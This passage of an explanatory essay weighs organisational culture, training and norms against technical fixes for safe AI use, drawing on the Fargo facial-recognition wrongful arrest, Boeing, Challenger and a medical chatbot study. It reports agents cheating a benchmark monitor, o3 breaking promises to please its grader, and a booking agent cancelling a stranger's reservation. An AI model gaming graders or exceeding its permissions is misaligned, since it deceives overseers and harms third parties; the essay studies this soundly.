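# Safe use of AI in organisations and societies: what practice, education and norms add to technical safety

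## What a culture of safe AI use means

A culture of safe AI use is the set of shared values and habits that determines how much weight people give to safety when it competes with speed, cost or convenience in their use of artificial intelligence. The phrase adapts "safety culture", a term nuclear safety experts coined in 1986 and airlines and hospitals later took up. Its advocates hold that the developer of an AI system (the organisation that builds it) cannot make it safe alone, because much depends on the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work or services). Sceptics reply that the effort should go into the technology, or that nobody has shown that culture has the effects its advocates claim.

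### One tool, two police departments

In the summer of 2025, police in the neighbouring cities of Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating similar bank frauds. West Fargo's department used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches billions of photographs scraped from the internet, according to a CNN story on KION's website. Officers ran photographs from the suspects' fake identity cards through the software, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible lead.

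West Fargo charged nobody because it lacked evidence, but it passed the lead to Fargo at Fargo's request. A Fargo detective then obtained a warrant, as MPR News reported in *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), and in July 2025 police arrested Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody, part of it in Tennessee while authorities there dealt with unrelated alleged probation violations. The case collapsed when she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She is now suing for $10 million. She says in her complaint, which ABC News covered in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), that she left jail to find she had lost her home and car. The city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to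 Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained the error in March 2026. His detectives had assumed that West Fargo also submitted the banks' surveillance photographs, but the search had used only the picture on the fake card. A thief can carry a card with somebody else's face on it. If the card did show Lipps, the software may have identified her correctly, and the detectives' mistake was to assume that the woman pictured on the card was the woman at the bank counter.

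The two decisions are not fully comparable, because West Fargo's concerned a separate fraud case in which the evidence may have been thinner. Still, the same search result led to no charge in one office and to jail in the other, and it isn't clear that a more accurate algorithm would have changed that.

### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The group used the term again in 1988 without settling its meaning. In *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), it gave the definition that later writers quote: an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety overriding priority, so that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

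The advisers divided the idea into two parts. Managers supply a framework of policies, resources and clear responsibilities, and staff at every level respond to it, well or badly. The advisers expected the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already". They answered that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, and they appended a long list of questions that an organisation could use to look for those signs in itself.

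Chernobyl is an awkward founding case for safety culture. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the same group drew on new Soviet studies and shifted the emphasis of its conclusions from the operators' conduct to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. It also described failings in how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety, so organisation remained part of the explanation. But anyone who cites Chernobyl to show that attitudes matter more than engineering is relying on the earlier account.

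The term spread anyway. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022) counted 649 journal papers with "safety culture" in the title by the end of 2018, very few of them from before 2000. Aviation, rail, petrochemicals and healthcare had all adopted the term, and a university medical centre in Amsterdam was the second most productive institution in the field. The story of the term's nuclear origin also reached medicine, where Medical Protection, a membership body for clinicians, has used Chernobyl to argue that a disaster rarely comes from a single isolated event.

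### Culture, climate, policy and law

People have used the term "safety culture" for forty years without agreeing on a definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, the plainest being "the way we do things around here". For AI, it is more useful to define safety culture narrowly as the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. The definition includes conflict because an organisation that looks after safety only when no other aim suffers has shown little about its culture.

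Safety climate is an older idea and easier to measure. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980 after studying Israeli factories, and defined it as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments" ("molar" here means overall). According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, he was challenging managers who blamed workers for poor safety, and he offered a survey that turned attention to management. The term now refers to what staff say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety.

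Scholars disagree about how culture and climate are related. Li and colleagues describe one camp that treats climate as a component of culture, and another in which senior management is responsible for culture, which creates the conditions for a climate that middle and lower managers look after. Researchers can rarely observe a culture directly, so they usually measure climate and draw conclusions about culture. Those conclusions can be wrong, because scores may rise after a poster campaign that changes no habits, and frightened staff may give very positive answers.

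A culture of safe use is also different from a written policy. The IAEA's advisers thought good practices insufficient if people apply them mechanically, and in many workplaces people do not apply them at all. In an investigation published in January 2025, Washington Post journalists identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Of these, 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those had records detailed enough to assess. In 15 of the 23, according to Biometric Update, officers had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. This breached municipal standards, according to Fortune (2025). The findings show that officers do not always follow written standards, but they cannot be used to estimate a national rate, because few departments keep such records and those that share them may be unusual.

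Legal compliance is a minimum standard for safety. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes three stages of development. At the first, organisations base safety solely on rules and regulations and regard it as something outsiders require of them. At the second, they adopt good safety performance as their own goal, and at the third, their people assume that they can always improve it. Organisations can use the scheme to assess themselves, and one organisation can show features of all three stages at once.

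### Three levers outside the technology

Technical safety work changes the AI system itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual examples: alignment (training or steering a model towards the behaviour its makers want), red teaming (probing it for known ways of failing) and filters that check for unsafe behaviour. People can also make the use of AI safer in three other ways, through practice, education and norms. Fargo's police turned to the first two within days of discovering their mistake.

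Organisational practice is the way an employer arranges the work. *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (Prairie Public, 2026) describes a temporary directive that restricts facial recognition to the criminal investigation division and requires a unit commander to approve each use in advance and track every submission. Searches must go through state or federal bodies, and detectives may no longer use another department's system.

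User education aims to teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skill people need to use AI, judge its output and decide when not to use it. The European Union has written AI literacy into its AI Act. Zibolski called the affair "a big training issue", and Fargo's investigators are to be trained to interpret facial recognition results.

Institutional norms are harder to identify because they may be unwritten. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. Lipps's complaint relies on the norm that police should not charge a person based only on a facial recognition match. She alleges that Fargo's police knew of this norm and ignored it, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

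It is common to separate these levers from technical work. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI should have to show that the risks stay below thresholds a regulator sets. It distinguishes technical evidence, about a model's outputs, internals and training, from operational evidence, which includes information security, emergency response and safety culture. The levers are harder to separate from each other. For example, a commander's approval is an organisational practice, but it will catch few mistakes if the commander has never learned what a match can and cannot prove.

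### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Much of the research on AI users concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. When the advice is wrong, this leads to over-reliance, which means following it anyway. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning because the last five were false alarms.

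Accident investigators also use this vocabulary, though a little more loosely. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system could not have recognised the lorry. It also found that Tesla's design had permitted the driver to over-rely on the automation by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

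A study that measures over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance can mislead. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100, and a clerk working alone gets 80 right. If she accepts every answer the tool gives, she makes ten mistakes, all from over-reliance. If a stern warning then makes her stop using the tool, her over-reliance falls to zero but her mistakes double to twenty. The warning would look like a success in a trial that measured only over-reliance.

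The Lipps case is only partly an example of automation bias. On Zibolski's account, his detectives were wrong about which photographs their colleagues had searched with. They misplaced their trust in a procedure, and a detective with no special deference to computers could have made the same mistake.

### What a study can measure

Anyone who claims that a training course or a new rule "works" has to say what it improved. Studies can measure what people know, what they do, how many errors get through, and how much harm follows. For police facial recognition, a researcher might test whether officers understand that a match is only a lead, count how often they look for independent evidence before making an arrest, or count how many of the people they arrest turn out to be innocent. To measure harm, she might record how long those people spent in jail and whether they lost their homes.

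Each outcome only weakly predicts the next. People may not act on what they know when they are short of time or when nobody asks whether they checked. The departments in the Post's investigation had standards that their officers did not apply. Checking, in turn, does not remove errors when people check the wrong thing. Zibolski said the state's attorney's office reviewed the Lipps file before the charges went ahead, but a reviewer who reads only the detective's summary will tend to repeat the detective's mistake.

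An intervention can halve the number of errors without reducing harm much, because most errors do little damage before somebody catches them, while a handful do nearly all of it. Serious harm is also rare, so small studies are unlikely to detect a change in it. Suppose one arrest in a thousand is wrongful and a training course cuts that to one in two thousand. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 47,000 arrests in each of its two groups. Researchers therefore tend to measure knowledge or behaviour, which they can do with a few hundred volunteers, and infer the effect on harm.

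The chain can also work without its early steps. Fargo's ban on using other departments' systems may prevent another bad search even if no detective learns why the last one went wrong.

### What people disagree about

Zibolski blamed a lack of training, and Lipps also alleges that Fargo failed to train its officers properly. But it is an open question whether education works. System safety is an engineering discipline that treats accidents as products of a whole system of people, machines and rules, and its researchers tend to think education is the wrong place to start. Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that operators' errors are a product of their working environment, and that reducing those errors requires changing that environment.

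People also disagree about checks such as human review, in which a person must check or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Lawmakers favour it, as do police chiefs under pressure. Critics fear that reviewers will approve outputs without properly checking them and take the blame for failures they had little control over.

The claim that culture causes safety is hard to test for a different reason. If fewer patients come to harm on hospital wards with good climate scores, the culture may be protecting them. But staff may also score their ward well because little has gone wrong there lately, or generous staffing may improve both the scores and the care.

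Organisations may also fail to follow their own rules. The police records are discouraging, but they cover one technology in one profession, and hospitals, banks or AI developers may do better or worse. Norms are more vulnerable to this problem because they depend on people believing that others keep them. A detective who sees colleagues make arrests on a match alone, with no consequences for anyone but the suspect, has less reason to avoid doing the same.

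## The view that safety must be built into the technology

If officers ignore written standards and norms wear away, one answer is to build AI that does little damage even when people are careless. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) objected to the phrase "making AI safe". He compared researchers who take AI systems as given and then try to make them safe to people who must make an alien spaceship safe. He wants systems that are "safe by construction", with proof of safety before release, as in aviation and nuclear power.

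Chemical engineers reached this view decades earlier. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, first set out the idea of inherently safer design in 1978, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Such a design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. Maitland (2015), in *Day 353*, recalls Kletz's advice to "try to change situations, not people", and his remark that blaming an accident on human error was like blaming gravity for a fall downstairs.

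### One fix reaches every user

When a developer corrects a fault in a model that it runs on its own servers, every user gets the correction, including those who would never read guidance or attend a course. A fault in the model also reaches every user. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that a fleet of autonomous vehicles with a shared defect does more harm than one bad driver. But a single repair can fix the whole fleet, whereas bad drivers have to improve one at a time.

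Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a million answers a day and 2% of them contain a serious error, which makes 20,000 errors. A fix that halves the error rate prevents 10,000 of them. Now suppose the developer leaves the model unchanged and a training course reaches 30% of users. If errors are spread evenly across users, those people receive 6,000 a day. If the course lets them catch a quarter of the errors they would otherwise have missed, it stops 1,500.

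| | Errors stopped each day | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 20,000 |
| Course only | 1,500 | 18,500 |
| Model fix only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 10,750 | 9,250 |

The fix is nearly seven times as effective as the course. To match it, the course would have to reach every user and teach them all to catch half of the errors. A fix that cut errors by only 7.5% would be as effective as the course is now.

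The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If the 30% who take the course are doctors and engineers who receive 90% of the harmful errors, the course prevents 22.5% of the harm, still less than half of what the fix prevents. The result depends more on how users respond to the fix. Suppose they had been catching half of all errors unaided, so that 10,000 a day got through. If they then stopped checking altogether because the model had improved, 10,000 would still get through and the fix would have no benefit. That is an extreme case, but smaller lapses in checking would also reduce the benefit. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model also gains nothing until it installs the new version.

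Non-technical measures can also reach many people. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that legislation and enforcement had fairly modest effects, but noted that the total benefit could still be large because a law covers so many workers.

### Can developers find such fixes?

The calculation assumes that a fix exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes for ten known failures. These included sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination (making claims that a source does not support) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

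For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small open model with it, and receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The rules barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using benchmark data, and disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

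On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

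The size of the gains matters for the reach argument. On sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score in one comparison, and 29% in another. A benchmark gap differs from an error rate in daily use, but if a fix removed a quarter of the errors in the worked example instead of half, it would still prevent 5,000 errors a day, more than three times as many as the course prevents.

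In a test closer to commercial practice, agents using Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results support starting with the model. However, they apply only to failures that can already be measured, because the agents need a benchmark to work on. The agents also needed oversight, as a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

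### Errors that people cannot see

One argument for fixing the model is that users cannot be relied on to catch its errors. In trials, ordinary users have missed AI errors, and specialists also struggle when the material is hard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the examples of weaknesses in a complex codebase and mistakes in an advanced proof. Training a model on human approval can make the problem worse, because the model can learn to please people at the expense of accuracy and so make errors that people are inclined to like.

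In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervising a system to become harder as its abilities pull further ahead of the supervisor's, especially when it works at machine speed. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee AI. A course that teaches a clerk to look up a citation can hardly teach her to find a flaw that a specialist would miss.

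Building safety into the technology still depends on human judgement, because developers make mistakes too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to check. If AI agents do that research, their results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither the agents nor human researchers notice. A developer might then release an unsafe system, believing it to be safe.

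Russell would avoid this by relying on proof instead of inspection. He suggests building AI from components that engineers understand, or limiting it to choosing valid steps in a mathematical argument. But he conceded in 2024 that his preferred kind of replacement for today's chatbots was "still some distance away".

### When the system's aims are wrong

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes and from misuse, in which the user intends harm. They define misalignment as harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent, using "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases learned in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misalignment in future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks. If such an agent pursued aims that nobody had given it, its user's good judgement would offer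 little protection.

The catastrophe is a forecast, but AI agents have already taken unwanted initiative in small ways. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case from Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for that and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the booking.

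A course would probably have taught him little beyond not giving an agent access to his bookings. A better-behaved model could have prevented the problem, but so could the gym's software, which should have blocked one customer from cancelling another's place. Lu and Bengio count the missing check as a failure of the surrounding system.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that training itself can produce wrong aims. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, often from an automated grader. A model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. These look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things.

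To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run.

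| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Sensitivity to the grader increased greatly with more reinforcement learning. An average over 14 coding evaluations also rose, though unevenly across evaluations. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used.

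The study supports the claim that some dangers begin in training, where users cannot intervene. It also gives technical optimists reason to worry, since a model that follows its grader may do well on safety tests because it is being graded and behave differently when it is not. The benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues are graders too. Their unseen benchmark and simulated conversations guard against simple overfitting, but they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

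### Remove the hazard before training the worker

Safety engineers rank design above training for reasons unrelated to machines' aims. Their standard ranking is the hierarchy of controls, which lists ways of dealing with a hazard, generally from most to least effective. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for occupational safety (NIOSH), has five levels. The AI examples below are set in an imagined clinic that uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicine doses.

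| Level | At work | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the toxic chemical | Stop using AI for questions about doses |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Replace the chatbot with a search tool that shows only the approved leaflet |
| Engineering controls | Put a barrier or ventilation between the worker and the hazard | Have software block any answer that gives more than the maximum dose |
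| Administrative controls | Train workers, rotate jobs, limit access | Teach staff how the chatbot fails and ask them to check its answers |
| Personal protective equipment | Issue respirators and hard hats | Give patients a dose chart to compare with each answer |

The last comparison is loose, because a dose chart is not worn, but like a respirator, it protects only people who use it properly every time. NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they need little human action, whereas the lower two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Elimination and substitution may also be cheapest at the design stage and hard to add later, which is a reason to involve developers early.

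International standards contain a shorter version. ISO/IEC Guide 51, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. This order is based on the assumption that a product's built-in features will probably keep working, while guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The EU's AI Act uses the same order. The current text of its rule on risk management, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and provide deployers with information and, where appropriate, training.

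Research on workplace accidents broadly supports the ranking. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls prevented injuries better than other approaches, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects over short periods, and training alone was ineffective. Only about a third of the studies they reviewed were of high quality, and their search ended in 2015. The studies also concern bodily injuries at work, so they apply only by analogy to harms such as a misleading paragraph from a chatbot.

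The ranking may fit hospitals less well, because much of their work consists of judgement and communication. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four NHS hospitals. They put 35 at the administrative level, which the hierarchy treats as weak, six at the engineering level and one under substitution. They suggest that this result may reflect the hierarchy as much as the hospitals. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic team simulation, and if a hazard arises because staff do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. The study did not measure whether the 35 measures reduced harm, so it gives reason to doubt the ranking but does not show that it is wrong.

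A fix to an AI model usually leaves the hazard in place and only makes harm less likely, so it is hard to class as elimination even though it changes the product itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes this point about training on human preferences, which leaves some risk of jailbreaks and harmful output. Fixes may also not last. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. In one public competition, participants compiled more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers.

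A fixed rule outside the model comes closer to a machine guard. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts "symbolic" guardrails, which apply explicit rules, with safeguards that rely on a language model and so can offer no guarantees. A rule that customers may cancel only their own bookings would have stopped the gym agent however it was trained. But each rule covers only one class of requirement, and someone has to think of it in advance.

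### Priority and sufficiency

Few people who want safety built into the technology say that deployment does not matter. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply the rest, partly so that competition does not push developers to cut corners. They leave aside harms that arise when many people and organisations interact; such harms often call for new norms or institutions. Lu and Bengio trace recent incidents to failures at several layers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for systems that are secure by design, as well as monitoring after release and research into how societies can adapt. Even Russell relies on regulators, because he expects companies to resist any demand for proof.

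Even successful alignment can increase the need for governance. An AI system that does what its user wants will also help a malicious user unless something stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so they consider good governance essential.

The remaining dispute is about what to do first and whether it would be enough. There is a good case for putting technical fixes first wherever a developer can measure a fault and correct it for everyone. Such fixes help less when the fault lies in how people use a correct output, as may have happened in the Lipps case.

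The claim that built-in safety is enough is harder to defend. The successful fix in the worked example still leaves 10,000 serious errors a day, and the harm they do depends on where they occur. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. The robot's developer may never learn which setting a customer has in mind. System safety researchers go further. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that nobody can achieve safety through the design of the model alone.

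## The view that safety belongs to the whole system

Dobbe's claim comes from system safety, a discipline that the engineer Nancy Leveson helped to found. She describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, much as a traffic jam belongs to a road and not to any one car. An inspector can learn how reliable a valve or a language model is by testing it alone, but whether it is safe depends on what people connect it to and use it for.

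Applied to AI, the argument starts from the claim that accidents arise from interactions between parts as well as from faulty parts, so a part that meets its specification can still contribute to an accident. Deployers, managers and regulators control many of those interactions, so a developer cannot secure safety alone. The claim about who controls the interactions is the weakest, because in some of the standard examples the manufacturer controlled them.

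### Parts that work in systems that fail

In older methods of safety analysis, engineers list the ways each component could break and work out the consequences. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces this approach to the 1940s. It suits machines whose accidents begin with a broken part. Software does not break in this way, and in the early 2000s Leveson proposed a different model, called STAMP. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or device that should have kept the system within safe limits acted wrongly, acted at the wrong time or did nothing. Dobbe quotes her judgement that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from mistakes in what programmers were asked to build, not from coding errors.

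A system's reliability does not determine whether it is safe to use. Dobbe pointed out in 2025 that facial recognition becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate if the people using it want to persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet pilots fly safely with them because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case. Boeing fitted new engines to an old design under competitive pressure, and added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing offered regulators the software's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence. The software worked differently in the MAX, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the key differences. In two crashes, in October 2018 and March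 2019, a false reading from one sensor led the software to force the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. Although the sensor failed, the software did what its specification required, and an airliner should be able to survive the loss of one sensor.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 involved an organisational failure as well as a faulty part. Rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold, and seven people died. People at NASA and its contractors had known of the weakness, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched anyway. In a 1996 study, she attributed the decision to the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm. Shuttles had come home with damaged seals before, and each safe landing made the damage easier to accept.

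Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in such cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode the warnings. The engineers were free to object, but nobody had agreed in advance that an objection of this kind would stop the launch. A better seal would also have prevented the accident, and Vaughan's account helps explain why nobody had insisted on one.

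Accidents blamed on "interaction" may sometimes be cases of bad design. Kroll and colleagues list Chernobyl as a disaster in which no specific component failed, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers later stressed that the control rods were dangerous as designed. If a badly designed part counts as working whenever it matches its blueprint, then it is true almost by definition that working parts can cause accidents. The claim becomes informative when nobody could have found the problem by testing the part alone.

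### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that American health systems used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs as a proxy for illness, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more to treat. Its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients.

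The problem was using predicted spending to measure need. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so an accurate forecast of their spending underestimated their need. The figures below are invented and assume that the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Offered extra care |
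|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (white) | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| B (Black) | 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 | No |
| C (white) | 3 | $8,500 | $8,500 | Yes |

The programme turns away patient B, who is as ill as A and more ill than C, even though every prediction is exact. More data or a larger model would therefore not help. A finance department could use the same forecasts to set next year's budget without a problem. The fault appears only when somebody uses predicted cost to decide who needs care.

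The developers could have noticed the bias by comparing the scores with a direct measure of health. According to Kroll and colleagues, they were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target hid it. A nurse in the programme was badly placed to notice, because she met only the patients it accepted. The health systems were better placed, since they held both the scores and the medical records and could have checked whether Black and white patients with equal scores were equally ill. A regulator could have required that check, but it was outside researchers who eventually did it.

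The case is strong evidence that a part can do harm while performing exactly as specified. It is weaker evidence that developers can't prevent such harm, because a developer who understood how hospitals would use the score could have designed it to predict illness instead of cost. This would have been a technical fix of the kind the previous section favours, and it would have reached every customer. But finding it required knowledge of American healthcare that no test of predictive accuracy would supply.

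### Good advice that does not reach the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs in use. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might suspect. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios to work through as if at home.

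The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

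| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who used a search engine, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people given chatbots, even though the model could name the condition 19 times out of 20. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

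In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full text. Participants then left many of those correct suggestions out of their answers. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points in the conversation and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the answer. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

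The models and the scoring also contributed to the participants' poor results. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were right, so participants, who had no medical training, had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The scoring favoured long lists, because one relevant condition was enough to earn the mark, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Even when tested without users, the models were mediocre at choosing the right action.

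It does undermine the usual ways of testing a medical chatbot before release. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The simulated patients only weakly predicted real people's choice of action, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the models have the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from" them.

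Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and all three are now old. Researchers have since tested newer ones, in ways that leave the main question open:

- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best, o1-mini, classified 74% correctly. No patients took part.
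- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Here too the models worked alone.
- *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in conversation with a simulated patient, which is the method that Bean and colleagues found unreliable.
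- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) enrolled real patients through the Google Health app, but they were preparing for an appointment, not deciding whether they needed one.

None of these repeats the 2024 experiment with a newer model and members of the public. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit.

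There is also a good candidate for a technical fix, which is to train chatbots to ask patients for the key facts, as doctors do, instead of waiting for patients to volunteer them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. It proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first. A developer could also train a model to give one clear recommendation instead of a list. If these changes worked, the developer would have fixed the interaction without any help from a deployer.

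### Who controls the interaction?

When a failure lies in the interaction, the developer may still have been able to prevent it, and the cases differ on this. When a person consults a general chatbot at home, there may be no deployer in between, and the developer designs the model, the screen and the warnings. The Boeing crashes show that safety analysis should include an organisation's management, but that organisation was the maker, which controlled the software and the information it gave to pilots and regulators. With Challenger, the contractor's engineers knew about the cold, and NASA, which operated the shuttle, decided to launch.

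Dobbe offers a clearer case of control that lay outside the technology. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe applies four conditions that anyone, or anything, controlling a process must meet:

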